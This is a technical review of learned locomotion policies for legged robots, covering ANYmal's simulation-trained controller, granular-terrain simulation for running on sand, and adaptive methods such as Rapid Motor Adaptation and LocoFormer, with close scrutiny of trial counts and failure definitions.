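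On the real robot, memory supported a reflex that nobody had programmed. When a front foot hit a step 16.8 cm high, the robot raised that foot higher on the next swing. The left front foot cleared at most 12.9 cm on flat ground but up to 22.5 cm after being blocked. The researchers calculated which past readings most affected the height command and found that those from the collision still had a strong influence while the robot was climbing the step.

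### Results outdoors and indoors

In a forest, Lee and colleagues compared the policy with an established controller that engineers had designed by hand. They measured speed and the cost of transport, which is the motors' mechanical power divided by the robot's weight times its speed:

$$\text{COT}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{12}\max(\tau_i\dot\theta_i,\,0)}{mgv}$$

Here $\tau_i$ and $\dot\theta_i$ are the torque and speed of joint $i$, $mg$ is the robot's weight and $v$ is its walking speed. A value of 1 means that the motors do as much work per metre traveled as lifting the robot one metre would take.

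| Ground | Policy: speed (m/s) | Conventional: speed (m/s) | Policy: cost of transport | Conventional: cost of transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moss | 0.452 | 0.199 | 0.423 | 0.625 |
| Mud | 0.338 | 0.197 | 0.692 | 0.931 |
| Vegetation | 0.248 | none given | 1.23 | none given |

The conventional controller worked on flat, open patches but often failed on loose branches, in thick vegetation and in mud. After each failure, an operator set the robot upright, and the measurements include only the stretches where it walked. Lee and colleagues point out that the table therefore understates their policy's advantage.

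The policy had no failures, but vegetation reduced its performance in ways that a count of falls would not show. It moved about half as fast there as on moss and used nearly three times as much energy per metre.

Lee and colleagues report that the robot "never failed" in the forest, but they do not state how many runs they made, how far the robot walked or for how long, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. They also do not give the depth or water content of the mud. For snow, running water and rubble, they provide only photographs and video, with no speed or energy figures.

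The indoor step tests had a stated number of trials, 10 for each height. The robot walked straight at a step for 10 seconds, and a trial succeeded if both the front and the hind legs got over it. The policy did better than the conventional controller both up and down. With a 10 kg payload, 22.7% of the robot's weight, the policy could get the robot over steps of up to 13.4 cm, while the conventional controller could not get it over any. With 10 trials, even a perfect score at one height would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, but the difference between the controllers is hard to attribute to chance.

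The payload also affected steering on flat ground. Lee and colleagues commanded the robot to walk in eight directions, and the policy's average heading error stayed within 10 degrees with or without the load. The conventional controller's error reached about 30 degrees when the robot walked sideways. On a wet whiteboard, the robot lost its balance and fell under the conventional controller but kept walking in the commanded direction under the policy. The researchers show this in a video but don't report how many attempts they made.

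### The case that simulating everything "may not be necessary"

Lee and colleagues conclude that simulating the variety of the physical world "may not be necessary", because their ANYmal robots walked through mud, snow and thick vegetation after training on rigid ground. Previously, they write, one could have supposed that a policy trained in simulation was limited by what the simulator could represent. The simulators that roboticists used could not represent these conditions. A more detailed simulation might take seconds to compute each time step, while reinforcement learning commonly needs millions of steps. On that view, walking robots would have had to wait for much better simulators.

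One robot crossing one patch of mud without having trained in mud is enough to show that such training isn't necessary, so the argument doesn't depend on a success rate. The evidence also goes beyond one lucky match between a material and a simulator setting, because robots of the same generation used exactly the same policy on mud, moss, snow and streams, with no tuning in between. A reasonable explanation is that a walking policy can work without identifying the ground material, as long as it responds when a foot lands late, slips or hits something. Rigid ground can produce all of these events.

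The robot trotted through some mud at about a third of a metre per second, which does not establish that it could cross deeper mud or go much faster. Another team changed the simulator for running on soft sand.

A later policy from the same laboratory reached its limit in a bog in Finland. Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025), in *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, describe surveys by ANYmal robots in forests in three countries. They used existing walking policies without changing the training for forests. In Finland, one robot sank into the bog up to its body. A policy that works by placing feet can do little once the body rests on the ground, and the team ended the mission.

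### Which conditions had stand-ins

Lee and colleagues provide some direct evidence about how their policy registered conditions absent from its training. After training, they froze the policy and trained a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct information available only in the simulator (terrain shape, friction and any external force on the body) from the policy's internal signals. They then applied the decoder to the real robot.

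When the robot carried the 10 kg payload, the decoder's output showed a force pushing the body down. In dense vegetation it showed a force opposing the robot's motion, and Lee and colleagues write that this makes the robot push its way through. On the wet whiteboard, the estimated friction dropped when the first foot slipped and stayed low during the crossing. It rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground, and the policy's memory also covers about two seconds.

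This supports the idea that random pushes in training stood in for weight and vegetation. But the decoder could only output force, slope and friction, so its output for a bush had to be some mixture of these. The sensible direction of the decoded force is more informative. Even so, a decoder can show that a network contains information without showing that the network's actions depend on it. A more direct test would be to train a policy without the random pushes and send it into the same bushes, but the researchers did not report doing this.

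For the other conditions, we have to infer from the simulator's contents what stood in for them during training. The whiteboard hardly counts as unsimulated, since the simulated slippery hills had low friction. Running water pushes on the robot, as the random forces did in simulation. In snow or moss, a foot sinks below the visible surface, but this can't mislead a blind policy. Even on the simulated rigid hills, its feet landed earlier or later than on flat ground. A branch across the shin resembles the edge of a step, and the simulator recorded contacts with the shins and thighs as well as the feet.

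The training simulation resembled mud less closely than it resembled the payload. Its random forces acted on the robot's body, while mud grips the feet. The closest simulated equivalent was probably a foot caught behind a step, which the robot can free by lifting it higher. But no simulated surface pulled on a foot as it lifted or kept sinking under the robot's weight. The policy's success in mud is therefore more impressive than its success with the payload, although it is hard to judge by how much because the mud's depth was not reported.

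### Randomization as one ingredient of several

Lee and colleagues started with two established practices, a realistic model of the motors and randomized physical parameters, but found that these "were not sufficient to achieve robust locomotion on rough terrain". They added the memory, the teacher and the adaptive curriculum, and tested how much each one helped by removing or reducing it.

These ablations were careful by the standards of the field, with five training runs per version from different random starting points and 100 simulated trials per test. Removing or reducing any of the three lowered performance in at least some tests. Without the curriculum, for example, teachers succeeded less often on the test terrain.

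All the ablations were run in simulation on rigid ground, and none removed the randomized friction, the random pushes or the built-in stepping pattern. They show which parts of the method helped the policy climb simulated steps. Randomization may have been essential in real mud, but the paper doesn't test which parts of the method helped there.

The curriculum experiment comes closest to testing randomization, because varying the terrain is a form of it. Both teacher policies trained on random terrain from the same ranges, and the one whose terrain matched its current ability did better. The benefit therefore depended on which terrain the policy trained on and when, as well as on how widely the terrain varied.

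### Four missions in an unfinished nuclear plant

The competition was the Urban Circuit of the Subterranean Challenge, which DARPA, the US defense research agency, held in February 2020 in an unfinished nuclear power plant in Washington State. Teams sent robots into an underground labyrinth to find objects such as backpacks and phones. One person could supervise the robots by radio, but nobody could go in to help them. Lee and colleagues write that their policy drove two ANYmals in four 60-minute missions with a "zero failure rate".

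Four missions with two robots add up to at most eight robot-hours. By the rule of three, eight hours without a failure would be consistent with a true rate as high as almost 0.4 failures per hour. The actual bound is higher because the robots did not walk the whole time.

Team CERBERUS wrote the field report, *CERBERUS* (Tranzatto, Mascarich and colleagues, 2022). It describes two of the four missions, one on each of the competition's courses, Alpha and Beta. The two walking robots, Bear and Badger, took part in both missions.

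On the Alpha course, Badger explored the main area of the upper floor on its own. A bug in its mission software then prevented it from returning when it lost its radio link and from looking for another route when it reached a dead end. An operator steered Bear down a first flight of stairs, but it then "could not proceed further", for reasons Tranzatto and colleagues do not give. A photograph of the competition in Lee and colleagues' paper shows an ANYmal on a staircase sloping at about 45 degrees, which may be the same descent.

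On the Beta course, Badger covered a large part of the upper floor until it got stuck on an obstacle and could not recover. It was out of radio contact, so the supervisor could not intervene. Bear kept going and found three objects, but another software bug repeatedly triggered a command to return home. After about 38 minutes the supervisor steered Bear more and more, and at 54 minutes took over completely.

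Tranzatto and colleagues mostly blame the autonomy software. The route planner did not account for which ground the robots could cross, so it sometimes sent them toward impassable places. They list getting stuck on an obstacle among the events the mission software failed to handle, and describe the walking itself as reliable and very resilient.

There is a good case for this division. A walking policy follows directions, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a blind robot will walk off a cliff if commanded to. If the planner directs a robot at something too tall to climb, better leg control may not help. Tranzatto and colleagues also attribute problems mainly to locomotion in the previous round, held in a mine in August 2019. The ANYmals used conventional controllers in that round, one of which relied on a map of the ground, and the team reports that errors in the map led to wrong leg movements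 that stopped the robots. With the learned policy, the team raised the walking speed from 0.2 to 0.45 metres per second, and the walking robots scored most of its points.

But the policy's developers had advertised its ability to get over unseen obstacles and singled out its reflex for freeing a trapped foot. When such a robot gets stuck on an obstacle, the walking policy has at least contributed to the failure. The verdict is also not independent, since Lee and two coauthors of the policy paper also signed the field report.

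The four deployments that Tranzatto and colleagues describe give a different score under each definition:

| What counts as a failure | Deployments that failed |
|---|---|
| The robot falls | None described |
| The robot gets stuck on an obstacle | 1 of 4 |
| The robot cannot continue after meeting an obstacle or stairs | 2 of 4 |
| The robot stops exploring early for any reason | 3 of 4 |
| The robot stops early or needs the supervisor to take over | 4 of 4 |

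Lee and colleagues do not define the failures they counted. "Zero failure rate" is consistent with the field report if it means that the robots did not fall, and perhaps also if it excludes failures caused by the planner. It does not mean that the robots finished their missions.

### Stuck, rescued or fallen

The same laboratory later held the policy to a stricter standard in *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022), using it as the baseline for a new controller with vision. In 10 trials per step height, each with a limit of five seconds, the blind policy's success rate dropped at 20 cm, where the front legs often got stuck. It also got stuck at every obstacle on an obstacle course, and the researchers had to lift and push the robot, which they counted as failing to follow the path without help. Badger had much the same kind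 of trouble on the Beta course, but in 2020 the policy was the new method rather than the baseline.

Some recent papers state in advance what counts as a failure. *LoComposition* (2026) counts any manual intervention as a failure in its tests of a Unitree Go2 robot. On a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, its main policy succeeded in 4 of 5 trials and a comparison policy in 0 of 5. The rule is strict and easy to check, but 4 of 5 is compatible with a true success rate from 28% to 99%.

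A survival rate can also mislead if its denominator is not the number of attempts. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) gives "survival rates" for a Go2. Under sudden sideways pulls, the new policy survived 18 of 20 and the manufacturer's built-in controller 5 of 20. On smooth stairs, the new policy scored 85 of 85 and one of the rivals 12 of 85. The staircase had 85 steps, so the stair figures appear to count steps rather than attempts. If so, 85 of 85 could describe a single successful climb, and 12 of 85 a single climb that ended after the twelfth step.

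Mattamala and colleagues counted interventions on long outdoor missions. A safety operator followed the robot with a remote control, and the researchers counted commands given within 10 seconds of each other as one intervention. The 16 missions covered about 4.1 km and required 67 interventions, or about one every 60 metres. The operator mostly stepped in because the planner could not find a path, so the total doesn't measure how often the robot fell. In undergrowth about half a metre tall, the team switched to the manufacturer's blind controller because it performed better there, but they still had to intervene about every 33 metres.

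In Switzerland, an ANYmal tripped and fell in very dense undergrowth while an operator was steering it by remote control. The fall is not part of the 16 missions because the team had judged the area too difficult for autonomous operation.

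## Soft sand at speed, where the simulator had to change

Raibo, a four-legged robot from the South Korean university KAIST, ran across beach sand at 3.03 metres per second, about nine times as fast as ANYmal trotted through mud. Raibo's feet sank completely into the sand whenever they carried weight. Raibo's policy had trained on simulated sand, unlike ANYmal's. *Learning quadrupedal locomotion on deformable terrain*, a 2022 master's thesis from Jemin Hwangbo's laboratory, describes the work, which Choi, Ji and colleagues published under the same title in *Science Robotics* in 2023.

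The simulator needed sand because, according to the thesis abstract, policies from simulation were "still not applicable on soft and deformable terrains, especially at high speed", since reinforcement learning is in general "not effective beyond the data distribution", meaning the range of situations that occur in training. Hwangbo also co-wrote the 2020 ANYmal paper, which concluded that simulating the variety of the physical world may not be necessary.

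### One author, two claims about unfamiliar ground

Taken literally, the two statements conflict. The abstract's explanation that an agent "cannot perform well in environments that it has not experienced" is too strong for ANYmal, which had trained on neither mud nor moss but outpaced the conventional controller on both.

It may be too strong for Raibo as well. The policy that ran on the beach also ran on wet sand, soil, hard asphalt and a soft air mattress. The simulated ground ranged from soft beach sand to something as hard as asphalt, but it always behaved like loose grains, whereas a mattress springs back. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Contact Model for Robust Locomotion of Legged Robots*, point out that the KAIST model applies no force to a foot as it lifts. Raibo therefore also coped with a condition that wasn't simulated, presumably because very soft sand was similar enough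 to a mattress. The abstract doesn't give the number of runs on any surface, so we can't tell how often Raibo succeeds on them.

Most of the conflict arises because the 2020 paper tested whether a robot could keep walking, while the KAIST work tested whether one could run. A policy might pass the first test and fail the second on the same sand. The review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) reports that policies from rigid-ground simulators have proved resilient, but that randomization reduces performance somewhat because it produces an average solution that does not suit any particular robot or terrain.

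Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the limit to the ground instead. They credit randomization with much of ANYmal's success, but expect it to help less on very soft surfaces, where contact works in a qualitatively different way. Comparing two kinds of training on one robot at several speeds can separate the effect of speed from that of the ground, and researchers have now run that experiment.

### How the sand model works

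Simulating every grain of sand can take days of computing for one second of motion. Choi and colleagues instead calculated the force on each foot from a formula. They adapted the formula from *Robophysical study of jumping dynamics on granular media* (Aguilar and Goldman, 2015), a study of a small spring-legged robot jumping on poppy seeds.

The usual starting point has two terms. Sand resists a slow push in rough proportion to depth $z$, and a fast foot meets extra drag that grows with the square of its speed $v$:

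$$F = kz + \alpha v^2$$

This did not predict the jumps well, and high-speed video showed what was missing. Under the foot, a cone of grains locks together and moves down with it. For a round foot of radius $R$, the flat underside of the cone shrinks as the cone grows:

$$A(z)=\pi\left(R-\frac{\mu z}{\tan\theta}\right)^2$$

Here $\mu$ is how much the cone deepens for each unit of foot depth, and $\theta$ is the angle of its sides, about 60° in loosely packed seeds. The foot has to move these grains as well as itself. Their mass $m_a$, called the added mass, grows with depth at the rate $dm_a/dz=\phi\rho\mu A(z)$, where $\rho$ is the density of a grain and $\phi$ the fraction of the volume that grains fill. In the experiments it reached more than four times the mass of the foot. The upward force becomes

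$$F = F_p(z) + b\,\frac{dm_a}{dz}\,v^2 + m_a\frac{dv}{dt}$$

with $v$ measured downward. $F_p$ is the resistance to a slow push, now calculated for the cone's shape, and $b$ is a fitted constant greater than 1. The middle term is the cost of setting new grains in motion. Suppose that a foot with a 3 cm radius enters quartz sand that is 60% grain by volume, with $\mu=1$. Just below the surface this term is about 4.5 newtons at 1 metre per second and 40 newtons at 3, before multiplying by $b$. The last term makes timing matter, because grains that are already moving keep going when the foot slows down.

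The jumping robot's height depended on both how tightly the seeds were packed and how it timed its movements. With the seeds packed 5% more loosely, its best jump fell to about a third of the height it reached on hard ground. On loose seeds, a small hop followed immediately by a push-off gave a lower jump than a push-off alone, but pausing for 0.75 seconds between the two gave a higher one. A policy cannot learn about either effect from training on a rigid floor with varied friction.

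A buried foot also meets resistance when it moves sideways. Luo and colleagues, who extended the KAIST model to the large feet of a two-legged robot, calculate this resistance as

$$F_{\text{side}} = k_D\,d\,h + b_D\,v_{\text{side}}$$

where $h$ is the depth, $d$ the distance the foot has slid since it entered, $v_{\text{side}}$ its sideways speed, and $k_D$ and $b_D$ are constants. Choi and colleagues measured $d$ in a straight line from the point of entry, while Luo and colleagues add up the whole path. If a foot slides 3 cm forward and 3 cm back, $d$ is zero by the first definition and 6 cm by the second.

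Training still uses randomization, but it now varies the ground's properties as well as the robot's. Luo and colleagues randomized the packing fraction between 0.50 and 0.64, the cone angle between 40° and 75°, the friction coefficient between 0.2 and 1.3, and the stiffness against penetration between 8 and 1,400 newtons per metre. They also varied the robot's mass and sensor delays.

These formulas leave out some real behavior. The KAIST model applies no force to a rising foot, so it cannot reproduce mud's suction. Compact models of this kind also keep no lasting record of where feet have been, as Kadokawa, Matsunaga and colleagues (2026) note in *Memory-Efficient Parallel Policy Learning for Collapse-Reactive Retreat via Hybrid Terrain Modeling*. Yet Aguilar and Goldman found that seeds disturbed by one push resist a second push differently.

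### One humanoid, two kinds of training

Kamohara, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *GM-Loco*. They trained policies for the Unitree G1, a 35 kg humanoid, on rigid ground and on a granular model whose forces depend on the foot's depth, tilt and direction of motion. They tested the policies in a slower, more detailed granular simulation, with 100 episodes per ground type, and then on the real robot.

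| Ground | Commanded speed (m/s) | Trained on rigid ground | Trained on granular ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated basalt gravel | 1.0 to 2.5 | 98 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Simulated sand | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Simulated poppy seeds | 1.0 to 2.5 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Real dry sand | 0.5 and 1.0 | Walked, with similar accuracy | Walked |
| Real dry sand | 1.5 | Walked, much less accurately | Walked |
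| Real dry sand | 2.0 and 2.5 | Failed | Ran |
| Real basalt gravel | 0.5 to 2.5 | Failed at every speed | Walked and ran |

Tests on the dry sand of a beach volleyball court support both of Hwangbo's papers. Up to 1 metre per second, training on sand made little difference to how well the robot followed its commands. Above 1.5 metres per second, the robot could not walk without that training. The sand, the robot and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so speed determined whether the robot could manage without training on sand.

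Speed does not fully explain the failures, because the rigid-ground policy failed on basalt even at 0.5 metres per second. Kamohara and colleagues attribute this to the combination of slipping grains and an uneven surface. In simulation, the same policy had completed 98% of its episodes on basalt. On sand, the simulation seems to have underestimated the policy, which failed every simulated episode at commanded speeds of 1.0 metres per second and above, although the real robot could walk at 1.0 and 1.5. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, because the simulated robot also failed if it took more than 10 seconds to finish the course.

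Chance cannot explain the counts in simulation, but the real-robot evidence is weaker because Kamohara and colleagues don't report the number of runs at each speed. Their rigid-ground policy was also a weaker baseline than ANYmal's. It lacked the terrain encoder, the part of the team's full system that reads recent sensor history, whereas ANYmal's policy relied on a two-second memory. A rigid-ground policy with a good memory might have stayed upright at higher speeds.

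Success on deep sand depended on which sand model was used in training. On simulated sand 30 cm deep, policies trained on the new granular model succeeded in 85 of 100 episodes, compared with 8 for those trained on the model of Luo and colleagues and 3 for those trained on a model that combined vertical sand forces with ordinary friction. Kamohara and colleagues attribute the gap to sideways forces, and report that extra randomization helped the weaker models but did not close the gap. The test somewhat favored their own model, because its formula had been fitted to data from the same kind of detailed simulation used in the test. On flat simulated poppy seeds, policies trained on any of the three models succeeded every time.

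Luo and colleagues tested their policy on a real two-legged robot. The robot completed 10 walking cycles at 1.2 metres per second on each of seven surfaces, including sand, grass and foam, without a failure. Ten such cycles on one surface are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%. On one of the foams, they also tried policies trained on simpler ground models, including a rigid one. With these, the robot lifted its feet too little and either reached its joint limits or lost its balance.

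Rigid ground can still be useful for training. Kamohara and colleagues began with hard ground and softened it gradually. Lee, Kim and colleagues did much the same for a simulated Unitree Go1. Their policy trained only on rigid ground for the first 4,000 of its 20,000 iterations, so it had already learned to walk there, yet they present its good performance on rigid ground as generalization "without explicit training".

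### Lunar soil

The same comparison matters for walking robots sent to the Moon, because loose soil covers much of its surface. Vyas (2026), in *Locomotion analysis of a quadruped interacting with the lunar granular surface*, trained a simulated 13.5 kg quadruped on rigid ground and on a model of lunar soil. Training on soft soil from the start produced only small scuttling steps, so Vyas started the soft-soil policy from one that could already walk on rigid ground. With the resulting policy, the robot took shorter steps than with the rigid-ground policy and kept its feet on the ground longer.

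Vyas concludes that soft soil raises energy use, but the figures support this only at the slower speed. Over 100 traversals at 0.2 metres per second, the robot averaged 382 joules for 10.6 metres on rigid ground and 409 joules for 9.6 metres on soil, or about 18% more per metre. At 0.4 metres per second, energy use per metre was nearly the same on both surfaces. Each policy appears to have walked only on the kind of ground it had trained on, so the comparison shows how the gait changed but not how the rigid-ground policy would have fared on soil.

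In *Toward Lunar Legged Robots*, Fuhrer, Church and colleagues (2026) tested the 16 kg robot Magnecko on an indoor field of imitation lunar soil in Cologne. Its policy had been trained on rigid ground. During the tests, a tether carried part of the robot's weight to imitate lunar gravity. On the slope of a large crater, the front legs sank in and the back legs slipped. The robot reached the rim, but the operator had to change the commands partway up to work it free, so the climb doesn't show that the policy could manage the slope without help. Fuhrer and colleagues say the policy struggled because its training did not include sinking. That is plausible, but they had no policy trained with sinking to compare it with, and they describe the tests as qualitative.

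In one simulated study, however, a robot handled soft ground without having trained on it. In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) deliberately left soft contact out of training for a four-legged robot with an arm, then tested it on simulated lunar soil from loose to dense. The robot had to bring the end of its arm to a target position and angle. Its average errors were 3.2 cm and 6.8° in the standard conditions, and it stayed about as precise across the soils. Placing an arm accurately depends less on the ground than running does, so the result is consistent with the pattern on the volleyball court.

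### How speed uses up the safety margin

A robot's safety margin is the amount of unexpected sinking, slipping or delay it can absorb before it falls. Speed reduces this margin in several ways. The G1's policy issues new commands 50 times a second, so the robot travels 1 cm between commands at 0.5 metres per second and 5 cm at 2.5 metres per second. A faster foot also meets more drag from the grains. Farook Deen, Adak and Fuentes, in *Rapid Quadrupedal Locomotion on Deformable Terrain*, add that a robot's motor limits only begin to matter at high speed.

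Designers can leave a margin for sinking without simulating sand by making the robot lift its feet higher. The full system of Kamohara and colleagues learned to lift the G1's foot about 9 cm on stiff simulated ground and up to 16 cm on softer ground. ANYmal lifts a blocked foot higher by reflex, which may have given it room to sink that the low-stepping policies on foam lacked.

A policy with extra margin usually uses more energy or moves more slowly. In hardware tests, Luo and colleagues compared their policy with one that had a memory and had trained on varied rigid terrain. The rigid-ground policy walked at all four commanded speeds, from 0.3 to 1.2 metres per second, but used between 28% and 54% more energy per metre than theirs. The two policies differed in more than the ground they trained on, so the soft-ground model may account for only part of the difference in energy use.

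A claim that a robot can walk on sand is therefore incomplete without a speed, a depth and a slope. On the volleyball court, the G1's rigid-ground policy could walk on sand at 1 metre per second but not at 2.

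## Policies that adapt as they walk: sand, stairs and damaged legs

A robot may cross sand because its gait tolerates many kinds of ground, or because its policy detects the change and walks differently. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) makes this distinction between domain randomization and methods that identify the current situation. It reports that adaptive policies, when training succeeds, often perform better and cover more conditions.

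Two projects credit online adaptation for their robots' success in conditions outside training. Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) took a small four-legged robot over sand, mud and trail stairs in 2021. LocoFormer, released in 2025, kept robots moving with locked knees or with their lower legs cut off. In both projects, most of the evidence for adaptation based on counted trials comes from simulation. The reports give no trial counts for the tests on sand, stairs and damaged legs.

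### How Rapid Motor Adaptation works

*RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) used the Unitree A1, which weighs about 12 kg. The policy was blind, like ANYmal's, but had no built-in stepping pattern, so a programmed foot lift cannot explain how the A1 got through mud.

The simulator describes the robot's situation with 17 numbers: the added mass and its position (three numbers), the strength of each of the 12 motors, the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. An encoder network $\mu$ compresses this description $e_t$ into eight numbers, $z_t$. The base policy $\pi$ combines them with the robot's current state $x_t$ and previous action $a_{t-1}$ to choose the next joint targets:

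$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,\,a_{t-1},\,z_t)$$

Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so the eight numbers come to encode whatever helps the robot walk and need not match any physical quantity. For example, if a heavy load and weak motors require the same correction, the numbers can be the same for both.

As in teacher and student training, another network must recover this information from the real robot's own sensors. The adaptation module $\phi$ estimates $z_t$ from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

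$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50:t-1},\,a_{t-50:t-1})$$

The training program adjusts $\phi$ to reduce the squared error $\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$ while the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates. These estimates are poor at first, so the module also learns from bad walking. On the real A1, the base policy issues 100 commands a second, and the module updates its estimate about 10 times a second. Neither network's weights change during deployment.

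The training program varied these settings, and Kumar and colleagues tested the policy in simulation on slightly wider ranges:

| Setting | Training | Simulated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 |
| Payload | 0 to 6 kg | 0 to 7 kg |
| Motor strength, relative to normal | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 |
| Joint stiffness $k_p$ | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 |
| Joint damping $k_d$ | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
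| Average time between changes | 2.5 s | 1 s |

The last row follows from the chance of redrawing the settings at each step, which was 0.4% in training and 1% in the tests. Training therefore included sudden changes mid-walk. The simulated ground was uneven but rigid, with no stairs or plants.

### Outdoor success rates without trial counts

Kumar and colleagues report no failures on sand, mud and dirt, in tall vegetation, or downhill over a mud pile. The robot succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and in 80% across a pile of cement and a pile of pebbles, both on ground that sloped steeply sideways. They do not say how many trials they ran in any of these conditions.

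A success rate of exactly 70% requires at least 10 trials, and exactly 80% requires at least 5. If the policy succeeded in 7 of 10 trials on the stairs, the 95% interval runs from 35% to 93%. For 4 of 5 on the piles, it would run from 28% to 99%. The perfect record on sand could come from any number of trials, and five successes in five would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 48%.

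The A1 may not have needed adaptation to walk on sand. Its training reward stopped rising with speed at 0.35 metres per second, so it presumably walked at about that speed or slower. The G1 humanoid, using a policy trained on rigid ground, walked on dry sand at 1 metre per second without an encoder for recent sensor history. The robots differ, but slow walking on sand is evidently possible without much adaptation.

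### Switching the adaptation off

Kumar and colleagues compared three controllers indoors on the real A1: the full system, the base policy without the adaptation module, and the controller Unitree supplies with the robot. Each controller got five trials per task, but only two if it failed drastically, to protect the hardware.

The full system stepped down from 15 cm in 80% of trials, and crossed a memory-foam mattress and a strip of uneven foam every time. Unitree's controller failed on the uneven foam and struggled with large steps. If Unitree's controller had only two trials on the uneven foam, the full system succeeded in 5 of 5 trials and Unitree's in 0 of 2. Two equally good controllers would produce that split by chance about one time in 21.

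The payload test showed the clearest difference in behavior. Unitree's controller began to sag at 8 kg and fell under heavier loads. The base policy without the module mostly stayed upright, but above 8 kg it stopped moving forward. The full system carried up to 12 kg, twice the training maximum, with what Kumar and colleagues call a high success rate. Mass was randomized during training, so only the heavier values were new.

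They conclude that the adaptation module is critical for these tasks. But the base policy learned to walk with eight informative numbers, and removing the module takes away something it had learned to rely on. A fairer opponent is a policy that trained on the same ranges and never had the numbers. Kumar and colleagues trained one, but ran it only in simulation:

| Policy, in simulation | Success rate |
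|---|---|
| Base policy given the true $z_t$ | 76.2% |
| Full RMA | 73.5% |
| Fixed policy trained without $z_t$ | 62.4% |
| RMA with adaptation switched off | 52.1% |

Each figure averages 1,000 episodes for each of three trained copies. Switching the module off lowers RMA's result by 21 percentage points, but RMA beats the fixed policy by only 11. About half of the module's apparent benefit therefore disappears when RMA is compared with a policy trained to work without adaptation. The remaining gain is substantial, and RMA's estimates were good enough to bring it within three points of a policy given the true values. The researchers did not test the fixed policy on the real robot, to avoid damage, so the benefit there of adapting to conditions rather than just tolerating them is unknown.

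Kumar and colleagues also recorded the module's output while the A1, with plastic wrapped around its feet, crossed an oily plastic sheet. About two seconds in, the robot slipped. The two plotted components of $\hat z_t$ shifted and stayed shifted, the knee torque settled slightly higher, and the stepping rhythm roughly recovered. When someone threw a 5 kg bag onto the robot's back, two other components changed similarly. So the module responds to slips and loads, both of which training included. They published no such recording for sand or mud, where it would be more informative. They report success in 90% of runs over the oil. Five trials can't produce that figure, so they must have run a different number, which they don't state.

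### What training should "encompass"

Kumar and colleagues offer "a few speculations" about why RMA works, including that the situations in training "should encompass what the robot will encounter in the real world". They also stress that the robot had never seen sinking ground, obstructive vegetation or stairs. Taken literally, the two statements conflict, because the training did not include stairs.

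These results are consistent if the simulator included conditions with effects similar to the real ones, as ANYmal's did. For example, a plant that holds back a leg may have much the same effect as a weak motor. Kumar and colleagues attribute the failures to sudden drops on the stairs and rocks that blocked several legs at once, and they blame the robot's lack of vision. The failures also fit this explanation, because gently uneven simulated ground would rarely produce similar conditions.

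If RMA depends on such stand-ins, it should fail when its training lacks rough terrain. Smith, Kew and colleagues (2021), in *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning*, tested this in simulation. They trained their own version of RMA on flat ground, varying mass, inertia, motor strength, friction and delay. It did well in 10 flat simulated environments with different physical settings, but its performance dropped sharply on rugged terrain and on ice with friction far below the training range. The drop supports the "encompass" remark, since the adaptation module could not make up for missing variety in training. It does not contradict the outdoor results, because Smith and colleagues chose these tests to be unexpected and used a different learning algorithm.

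Smith and colleagues instead favor continuing to train on the real robot. Their A1 had learned to sidestep on flat simulated ground, but it fell on carpet, a doormat and 4 cm of memory foam. After less than two and a half hours of practice on each surface, it sidestepped consistently. RMA cannot improve this way because more experience of a surface does not change its weights.

### The same method on two legs

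In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022), Kumar, Li and colleagues applied the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot. The module now used about two seconds of history, but its estimates were still imperfect, and a base policy trained with perfect information did worse when it relied on them. The researchers therefore trained the base policy further using the module's estimates. In 10 simulated episodes of up to 20 seconds, the average time before a fall rose from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, compared with 14.2 for a policy given the true values.

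They also ran a version of the switch-off test in which the module made one estimate at the first step and the program then froze it. The robot fell after 7.1 seconds on average, half as long as it lasted with a continually updated estimate. So updating helps, but the frozen estimate was little better than a guess, because at the first step the module had almost no walking data to base it on. Freezing the estimate after a few seconds of walking would show whether the policy needs constant updates or just one good estimate.

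One comparison on slippery ground tested adaptive policies against a fixed policy trained with the same randomization, which included friction as low as 0.3. In a separate, more detailed simulator, the fixed policy stayed upright at friction down to 0.3 and the adaptive policies down to 0.2. On normal ground, all the learned controllers could follow all 147 speed commands. Adaptation helped the robot stay upright on more slippery ground in this test, but much of its stability did not depend on adaptation.

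The real Cassie robot towed a wheeled load of about 40 kg, crossed wet plastic, and walked over scattered foam and planks, though its training never varied the softness of the ground. The team repeated the towing and foam tests twice with consistent results, but two successes in two attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%.

### LocoFormer and its 100,000 bodies

*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) varied the robot itself, whereas RMA varied the conditions around a single robot design. Deepak Pathak, who co-wrote both RMA papers, is a founder of Skild AI, the company behind LocoFormer.

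The training program generated about 100,000 robots with two or four legs, some of them on wheels. It varied their joint arrangements, masses, joint limits and motor controller gains. The policy receives no description of its body and must infer it from how the body responds to commands.

RMA's half-second history is too short for adaptation that takes several seconds. LocoFormer uses a transformer, a type of network that can draw on any earlier step still in its memory. It processes the history in segments of 128 steps and stores its internal results for the previous segment. Each of its six layers can reach one segment further back, so the policy can draw on up to 7 × 128 = 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. Liu and colleagues describe this adaptation over seconds as at least 100 times longer than in earlier work, but 18 seconds is only 36 times RMA's history and nine times the two seconds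 in ANYmal's policy.
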